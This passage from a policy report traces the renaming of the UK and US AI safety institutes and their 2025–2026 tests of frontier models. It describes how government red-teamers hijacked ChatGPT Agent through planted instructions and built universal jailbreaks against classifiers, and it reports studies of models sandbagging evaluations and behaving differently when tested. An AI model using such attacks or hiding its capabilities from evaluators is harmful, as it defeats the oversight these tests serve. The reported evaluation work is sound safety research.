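Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names CAISI in 17 recommended actions. In February the unit had seemed likely to lose most of its staff, so this was a recovery, at least on paper.

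The most relevant action puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies with expertise in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The administration reasoned that America had the most capable models, so dangers found in them were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This gave a government that disliked regulation a reason to test American models. Like Lutnick's statement, the plan does not specify testing before release.

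Several other actions concerned foreign AI. CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' systems used in the American economy and help intelligence agencies follow foreign frontier projects.

Further actions gave it a part in protecting developers from hackers and insiders, writing standards for high-security data centres, sharing information about threats to infrastructure and preparing for AI incidents. It would also hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year and help other agencies test AI for their own purposes. Most of this work is useful, but it would take time from the small staff that tested new models.

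The plan restores some of what Lutnick's statement left out. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and "AI control systems". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would run the programme with CAISI's help. CAISI would also help organise a hackathon to test systems for transparency and "use control", among other things. This research is relevant to loss-of-control risk, but recommending it is not an instruction to test new models for that risk.

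The plan reduces coverage of societal effects, however. In it, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use or build AI. That instruction went to NIST as a whole, not to CAISI, and the framework is separate from the tests of frontier models.

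The plan won support from people who wanted more government testing. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on national security evaluations first among the parts he welcomed, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Peter Wildeford, quoted in IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously". The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations but that its findings might lead other agencies to do so.

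The table below shows the American changes. Its "before" column is based mainly on what US AISI tested and agreed to in 2024, so it reflects the institute's practice more than its formal mandate.

| Subject | US AISI before 2025 | CAISI by July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biology tests | "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept |
| Cyber | Hacking tests | "cybersecurity" | Kept |
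| Crime | No known task | No specific task | Unclear |
| Bias and fairness | Partners encouraged to look for discrimination | "AI fairness" removed from partners' instructions | Dropped |
| Free speech | No known task | Check Chinese models for "censorship" | Added |
| Loss-of-control risk | Not in the joint tests | Research on "AI control systems", but no testing task | Unclear |
| Other societal effects | Not in the joint tests | No task for CAISI; NIST to cut "misinformation" from its framework | Unclear |
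| Foreign models | Not in the joint tests | "adversary AI systems" | Added |
| Standards | Guidelines for safe AI | "voluntary standards" | Kept |
| International role: cooperation | Work with other countries' institutes | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| International role: foreign rules | No known task | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | Added |

### Were the new names cosmetic?

Some of the people closest to the institutes thought little had changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said in the government's press release that its "focus from the start has been on security". In the US, MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had attacked the planned cuts in February, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On this view, both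 institutes had always worked mainly on dangerous capabilities, and the new names only made that clearer.

Others thought the new names marked a real loss. Carvao (2025) argued in July that the American change was "no accident" and that it replaced concern for long-term risk and public accountability with a preference for innovation, speed and competition "above all". Smith criticized the new instructions to partners as short-sighted. The article in Tech Policy Press argued that governments now studied harms that threatened the state and neglected bias and discrimination, which it called AI's most documented harms.

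Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of the UK institute examining the risks of using frontier models in defence, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She said evaluators should be insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced such a partnership that same day, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

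The British government added crime to its institute's remit and dropped bias in the same announcement, and the trade press disagreed about the direction of the change. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described an expanded role that added crime to the existing work on existential risks. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a shift away from broader social harms.

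For Britain, Hogarth's account fits most of the texts, since weapons, cyber and loss of control were in the remit before and after the renaming. But it leaves out the founding paper's promise to evaluate harms to society, including bias, which the institute's main tests already omitted in May 2024. In February 2025 the government dropped a commitment that, judging by the institute's published work, the institute was barely acting on. A subject can stay in the remit for years without anyone testing for it, so we can tell whether the institute kept testing for loss of control only from its later work.

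The American texts give less support to the view that the renaming was only cosmetic. CAISI kept the core tests on hacking and biology, and the security agencies had been taking part since 2024. But it also received jobs that had little to do with the old institute, such as looking for Chinese censorship and opposing foreign regulation. The House Science Committee (2026) wrote that Lutnick had "restructured the institute and its responsibilities", which is a fair description. The evidence that he removed existing tests of American models is much weaker. The joint tests of 2024 had not covered conduct or societal harms, so there was little of that kind to remove. But CAISI became less likely to add such tests later, because the new instructions gave its staff no clear reason to do so.

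The evidence that the governments signalled to companies that safety had lost official support is also stronger for the US than for Britain. Kyle said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also described loss of control as a catastrophe in the making. Vance and Lutnick gave no comparable warning. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. By July the administration's message was more mixed, with CAISI leading evaluations of the most capable American models.

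It is harder to tell how far the developers acted on this signal. On the day of the British renaming, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "continue to work closely" with the institute. His company had just signed its agreement with the British government, so he had a commercial reason to be friendly.

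## Tests of American models under the new names in 2025

Government testing of new American models continued in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave systems to both institutes, and Google gave UK AISI at least one model. But the institutes largely stopped publishing their findings on each one, so most of the evidence comes from the companies.

### What developers disclosed, model by model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after the British renaming and shortly before the American one. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that US AISI and UK AISI had both tested it before release. They looked for catastrophic risks in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in autonomous capabilities, meaning what a model can do by itself over many steps. Anthropic also promised them a "minimally redacted" copy of its report on the model's capabilities.

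That passage is two short paragraphs in a document of more than 120 pages, and it contains no results. Anthropic reported its own scores in detail, down to small groups of hacking exercises. For example, it reported that Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges it ran. Readers could learn that government evaluators had examined the model, but not whether they agreed with Anthropic about it.

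The table below draws on that system card, accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September, and press reports. "Not disclosed" means that the developer had not made the information public, though a test may still have taken place. The list is partial. The same developers released other models that year, including several after August, and governments may have tested those too.

| Release | Government body named | Timing | What it tested | What became public |
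|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), March | UK AISI | After release | Not disclosed | No result |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), April | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No safety report |
| Llama 4 (Meta), April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Brief model card |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May | US AISI/CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after release | Weapons, cyber, autonomy, safeguards | Kinds of safeguard weakness; no scores |
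| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), July | CAISI | Early access, then attacks on the released product | Product security | Two flaws, both fixed |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), July | UK AISI | From May, before release | Biological safeguards | Over a dozen vulnerability reports, shared with GPT-5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No safety report by late August |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August | UK AISI | From May, before release | Biological safeguards | As for ChatGPT Agent |
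| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic), August | CAISI and UK AISI | Before release | Safeguards | Kinds of weakness; no scores |

Some developers published very little about safety tests of any kind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, reported that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan did not report whether any government had tested GPT-4.1 or Llama 4. TIME reported in August 2025 that xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool.

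### How CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers two projects, one with each government.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, for instance to book appointments. OpenAI released it on 17 July, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They were looking for ways an outsider could harm an innocent user, whereas the 2024 tests had measured what a malicious user could get out of a model.

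CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought the product's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

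OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting the attack, but the product was apparently already on sale by the time of that report. OpenAI did not say how long users had been at risk, and it did not report that anyone had used the flaws. The early access seems to have been too short, or too limited, for CAISI to find the problem before the launch.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

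The British project was closer to the safeguard tests of 2024 but went much further. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of attack that work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

OpenAI gave the testers models with their safeguards turned off, prototypes of its protections and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which showed them where an attack was getting through. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that UK AISI could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

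UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product in some cases and how it enforced the rules in others. It also trained some of its classifiers (models that sort safe content from dangerous content) further. OpenAI did not say how long these repairs took.

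According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of protections had become substantially stronger by the end. Getting past them then required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing an attack would set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag such a person and that a ban would eventually follow. This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from the number of warnings. UK AISI tested with bans turned off, so OpenAI's account does not show how well bans would stop an attacker who kept opening new accounts.

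### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes began testing before release and continued afterwards.

Anthropic offered testers a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against each added layer of defence. They also received documents on the design of the safeguards and on weaknesses Anthropic knew about. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had helped.

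Some attacks used misleading text to make a classifier treat dangerous content as acceptable. Others disguised a harmful request or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. The government teams also built software that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched the weaknesses that misleading text could exploit. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguard architecture because a patch would have dealt only with that attack. It was still using the automated attack to improve its defences when it published the account. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took or how many weaknesses there were, and it did not separate the American findings from the British ones.

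Both companies' defences had serious gaps at the time of the tests, and the institutes found some that the companies had missed. But the institutes had more help than real attackers would have had, as OpenAI pointed out about its own tests, so the findings don't show how easily a member of the public could have broken the safeguards.

### Who published the findings

The institutes added almost nothing to these accounts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute thanked the companies for access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST did the same in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, a three-paragraph statement released on 25 September 2025. It presented the work as a way to "actively protect the private sector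 from AI security risks", a task it attributed to President Trump's AI Action Plan.

In 2023 Sunak had objected to developers marking their own homework. Two years later, government staff were doing some of the testing, but the developers decided which results to announce. The two posts described a fix for nearly every weakness they disclosed. OpenAI also said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gave no results from those evaluations.

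The institutes had good reason to keep the details of a working attack private, but that reason does not explain the lack of numbers. In 2024 they withheld the details of their jailbreaks and still published how often each one worked.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It called the release "experimental", but anyone could use the model, and within days Google had rolled it out to hundreds of millions of free users.

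At the White House in 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones, according to Fortune (2025). At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their two most relevant passages, quoted in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, commit signatories to assessing a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explaining "how, if at all" governments and others were involved.

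On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was no longer experimental. On 9 April Google would not answer Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing, according to PauseAI. The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME counted eight pages and Nolan six. Google did not mention outside testing in it. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations and a reference to "third-party external testers", whom it did not name.

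In July the British minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest safety framework but did not say whether the company had complied. UK AISI is part of her department, so officials could have found out when the institute received the model.

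The campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), on 29 August. Sixty parliamentarians signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model and give the dates of the tests.

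Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan's article quotes only that statement, which could easily suggest that UK AISI had tested the model before its launch. TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after 25 March.

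Google did not say when it gave UK AISI the model or what the institute tested. If UK AISI had the model before the final version came out, Google could argue that the test preceded the full release. I don't give this argument much weight, because an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

The charge of secrecy was stronger than the charge of skipping tests. The Seoul passages do not require developers to give governments their models before release, and Google says it had run its own tests by then. PauseAI accused Google only of breaking the "spirit" of the first promise. But Google had also promised to explain any government involvement, and for more than five months after the release it did not say publicly whether there had been any.

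Google had let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra before release, so its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a step back. The British government could not prevent this, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. According to TIME, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration.

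### Britain's new agreements with developers

The British government relied instead on voluntary agreements, several of which it made in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, who had become UK AISI's director a few months earlier, lists memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere (Beaumont, 2025). All three are broad agreements with the government as a whole. Beaumont writes that they include commitments to work with the institute, but he does not say whether any of them provides for access to models before release, which the American memoranda of August 2024 explicitly covered.

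UK AISI also began a research partnership with Google DeepMind late in the year. It covers shared data, joint publications and research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy. Beaumont did not mention early access to Gemini models, which had been at issue in August.

Such partnerships can make the institute better at testing because its staff learn how the models and their safeguards work, but they also give it a reason not to embarrass the companies. Khlaaf argued in February that evaluators should be insulated from industry partnerships, but by December the government had moved further away from that.

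### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The government published UK AISI's first public overview of its results on 18 December 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Until then, the institute had mainly shared its findings within government and with the companies, it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests on more than 30 models. In cyber tests, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023. These figures are averages over ten attempts, a stricter measure than the Pass@10 scores of 2024. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that typically requires more than ten years' experience. The institute also showed results for the first three stages of a nine-stage cyber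 range, where models had low success rates on the two harder stages.

The public learned more about the results of biology tests in 2025 than in 2024, when UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both joint reports. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet.

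UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but some took far more work than others. An expert broke one model's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the same protections on a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. The institute credited the extra layers of protection that some companies had added. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent models, and protections outside biology were often weaker. General ability was a poor predictor of safety, explaining only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in data from a public competition.

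UK AISI did not name any of these models or their developers, so the report could not help a hospital choose between two products or show an MP which company had neglected its safeguards. It also did not show how much of the testing took place before release. The institute wrote only that it had access before the public "in some cases". It often had no access to the fine-tuning tools that customers use, although Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that tests should cover fine-tuning.

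The report also indicates that UK AISI's work on society continued after the renaming, although much of it examined how people use AI rather than testing new models. The institute studied whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, in research with over 76,000 participants, and whether people become emotionally dependent on them. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. UK AISI does not list bias among its areas of testing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned Fortune (2025) in February that it was unclear who would deal with such harms if UK AISI did not.

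### Tests of models' own conduct

UK AISI kept loss of control as a separate area of testing, and Beaumont wrote that the institute had deepened its assessments of alignment, which is whether a model acts as its operators intend. But the published results are mostly about capability.

The institute tested self-replication by giving models simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The models were better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto other computers and remaining there. The tests did not measure whether a model would try to replicate.

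UK AISI came closer to testing how models behave when it studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could hide a dangerous capability from every other evaluation. The institute confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model had sandbagged unprompted, and found none. In a few cases, models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

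The negative result is useful but limited, because the monitor looked for models that reasoned openly about underperforming. UK AISI accepted that a model might sandbag in ways the monitor could not detect. The institute's detection methods were also less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

Britain's institute continued to work on loss of control after its name changed, and the public record of that work is fuller for 2025 than for the joint tests of 2024. The American record is thinner. The test of Claude Opus 4 covered autonomous capabilities, but Anthropic released that model before US AISI became CAISI. After the renaming, the disclosures by CAISI and the companies about American models concerned safeguards, product security and national-security capabilities. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes at length Anthropic's own examination of the model for deception, hidden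 goals and blackmail, but its passage on the two institutes does not mention conduct.

### 2025 against the 2024 baseline

CAISI's published work on unreleased American models still involved only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. UK AISI had contacts with more developers, and the number of models it had tested rose from 16 in January 2025 to more than 30 by October. Its pace did not slow after the renaming, although the total includes models that were already public.

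Testing expanded in some areas. The evaluators of Claude Opus 4 considered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, where the published joint tests of 2024 had covered only biology. Safeguard testing went from a short exercise before a launch to months of repeated attacks and repairs, and CAISI began testing whether a product was secure for its users.

In 2024 the institutes published long technical reports on two named models, with scores, error estimates and known faults. Neither institute appears to have published anything comparable on a named American model in 2025, and CAISI's detailed public evaluations that autumn were of Chinese models.

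The move to ongoing testing may be partly responsible. Evaluators can write up a test tied to one launch when it ends, but ongoing work has no natural date for a public report. OpenAI preferred ongoing work to one-off tests because it goes deeper, and the September results support that view.

The American renaming is another possible cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, 12 days before Lutnick renamed US AISI to CAISI, but the 2024 reports had appeared 13 and 28 days after the models they covered. At that pace, CAISI would have published any report on Claude Opus 4.

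## Five American developers sign with the US center, May 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI. On 5 May, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The announcement did not name those partners, but a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

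The announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order for mandatory review of new models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the reports cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, as the catalyst. A company that expects mandatory review has a reason to volunteer for something milder, although the negotiations presumably began before the reports. Review under the order Trump signed in June was also voluntary.

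Axios saw the agreements as part of a White House turn toward safety, but NIST's 2026 headline was about "national security testing", and the word "safety" does not appear in the text below it. In 2024, NIST had announced agreements on "AI safety research, testing and evaluation".

### The stated terms

As in 2024, NIST published a summary, and neither it nor the companies appear to have published the agreements themselves.

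The agreements keep the most important term from 2024, which lets CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. This settles whether CAISI would continue testing before release, which Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan had both left open. According to NIST, the 2024 memoranda covered "major new models". The 2026 summary omits "major", which might mean that smaller releases are now covered, or might mean nothing. The summary also doesn't give a minimum testing period.

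NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Although the mention of this practice is new in the announcement, Anthropic had already offered the institutes unprotected models in 2025. NIST did not say that the agreements require developers to do this. "Frequently" implies that CAISI sometimes has to test a model that refuses dangerous questions. A low score for such a model may reflect the refusals more than a lack of knowledge.

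The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which the 2024 summary did not mention. In those environments, evaluators could ask about real weapons or networks instead of harmless stand-ins. But the model would have to run on a system cleared for secrets, and NIST did not say whether companies would have to hand over their weights for that. It is also unclear who would run the tests. In 2025 Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may lead the classified ones. The public will probably learn less from classified tests than from unclassified ones.

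Evaluators "from across government" may take part, as some did in the 2024 test of o1. The main change is that NIST now presents this as a normal part of working with developers. The companies seem comfortable with CAISI as their point of contact in government. In August, OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

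The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" after a test. In 2024, US AISI had planned to give feedback on "potential safety improvements". Adding the word "voluntary" changes nothing, but "product improvements" could cover more than safety, such as fixes for security flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

The last stated purpose, to inform the government about AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition", has no counterpart in the 2024 announcement. To judge how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones, evaluators need to test both on ordinary work such as programming, as well as on dangerous capabilities. CAISI could therefore evaluate a new American model without looking for any risks.

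The 2026 announcement mentions no foreign partner, whereas NIST said in 2024 that US AISI would work closely with UK AISI on feedback to the companies. It also leaves out the joint research on how to reduce risks that the 2024 agreements provided for. The new research is meant to "better assess frontier AI capabilities and advance the state of AI security". NIST promised work "across a range of risk areas" in 2024, but the only risks it now names are those to national security.

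These omissions may exaggerate the change. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a broader programme than NIST does. Microsoft and NIST will develop ways to probe AI systems for "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes", with shared datasets and procedures for assessing "safety, security, and robustness risks". A model can behave unexpectedly without an attacker, so this comes close to testing its conduct. But the work is research on methods, and Microsoft did not say that CAISI would test any particular model this way. Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI, signed the same day, includes research on how conversational AI treats users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft lists nothing similar for the American agreement.

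Without the texts, we can't tell whether the five agreements are the same, how much notice a developer must give before a release, whether it may withhold a model, or whether CAISI needs the developer's permission to publish. NIST says the agreements were drafted with the "flexibility" to keep up with advances in AI, so the parties may be able to change how testing works without announcing it.

### More than 40 evaluations

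NIST also announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST gave no breakdown, and "such" refers to a sentence about evaluation before release, assessment after release and "other research", so the total may include many tests of models already on sale. Because that sentence is about agreements with developers, the total probably leaves out CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models, though this is an inference from the wording.

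It is also unclear when the count starts. If it starts with the August 2024 agreements, CAISI and its predecessor completed about two evaluations a month. If it starts with the June 2025 renaming, the rate is nearly four a month.

Very few of these evaluations have a public report. For American models, the only full ones appear to be the two from 2024.

A larger number of evaluations would not necessarily mean more thorough testing, because NIST did not define what counts as one evaluation. The 2024 test of Claude covered four domains and could count as one evaluation or four. Months of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers might count as one, and so might an afternoon spent running an old set of questions on a new model. CAISI's figure also can't be compared with UK AISI's, which counts models rather than evaluations.

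### Which models CAISI tested in 2026

Days after Trump signed the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Most evidence about American models therefore comes from their developers. In the table, "not established" means the evidence neither confirms nor rules out a test.

| Model | Developer's agreement with CAISI | Evidence of a US government test before release | Domains | Disclosed result |
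|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Since 2024 | Unnamed "government organizations" | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, manipulation (all outside testers combined) | Included in Anthropic's overall risk assessment |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Since 2024 | Anthropic worked with US agencies before launch; CAISI tested safeguards at an unstated time | Safeguards | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |
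| Muse Spark (Meta) | None by late June 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Argon (Google), Grok models (xAI) | All signed by May 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The last row covers many of the year's frontier models, so the table isn't evidence that CAISI tested few models. A signed agreement makes it more likely that CAISI tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, but it doesn't show that CAISI did so or what the results were.

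Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, because of the model's hacking ability. In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to evaluate cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not say in that passage which governments took part or which group tested what. CAISI may have tested the model for loss of control, or private testers and the British institute may have done all of that work. A year earlier, in its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had named both institutes and the subjects they tested.

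Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to a few trusted partners, but adds safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair has four headings that name UK AISI, covering cyber capability, safeguard strength, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. No heading names CAISI, although one section is on "additional external testers". Anthropic did work with US government agencies in the weeks before the launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 access*.

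Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Verdict reported that Anthropic watched a demonstration and judged that the method revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find similar ones without a jailbreak. The company had written in the system card that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

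Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The company said the classifier blocked the technique described in an Amazon report over 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it also said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

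This is the only specific American result from 2026 in the table, and it is hard to interpret. We know CAISI's view through Anthropic, whose model it was testing, and Anthropic needed to reassure its customers at the time. Anthropic did not say in that passage how long CAISI spent on the attacks or how often they worked. In 2024 the institutes published success rates for their jailbreaks, but for Fable 5 the public has only a qualitative description. The significance of the result also depends on when CAISI ran the test. If CAISI approved the old safeguards before the launch, then the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, suspended a model that its own testers had found well protected. If CAISI tested them only after the suspension, its verdict was not a pre-deployment result.

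### Meta

In late June, Meta was the only major American frontier developer without an agreement, and officials were pressing it to sign, according to a New York Times report cited by Quartz (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped to "sign the agreement soon". Meta does not appear to have announced a signature since. Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it reported in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

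Meta had released Muse Spark in April, before the May signings. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites "rigorous evaluation" under the company's own framework, along with broader safety testing. Meta kept the model proprietary, unlike its Llama models, which anyone could download. If a government tester found a serious flaw in Muse Spark after release, Meta could still change or withdraw the model, which it could not do with a model already on other people's computers. An agreement covering tests before release would therefore matter most if Meta released its most capable models openly again.

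At a White House meeting on 4 August, Meta and the other companies present agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Joining it does not mean signing with CAISI, and Fortune did not report that Meta had also signed.

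### Anthropic's agreement and its dispute with the Pentagon

In May, Anthropic had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's CAISI while it was in a legal fight over its treatment by the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Khaleej Times reported. The Pentagon responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian". Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months, and two lawsuits were unresolved when CAISI made its announcement, according to Tom's Hardware.

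The dispute also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was the center's director for only four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

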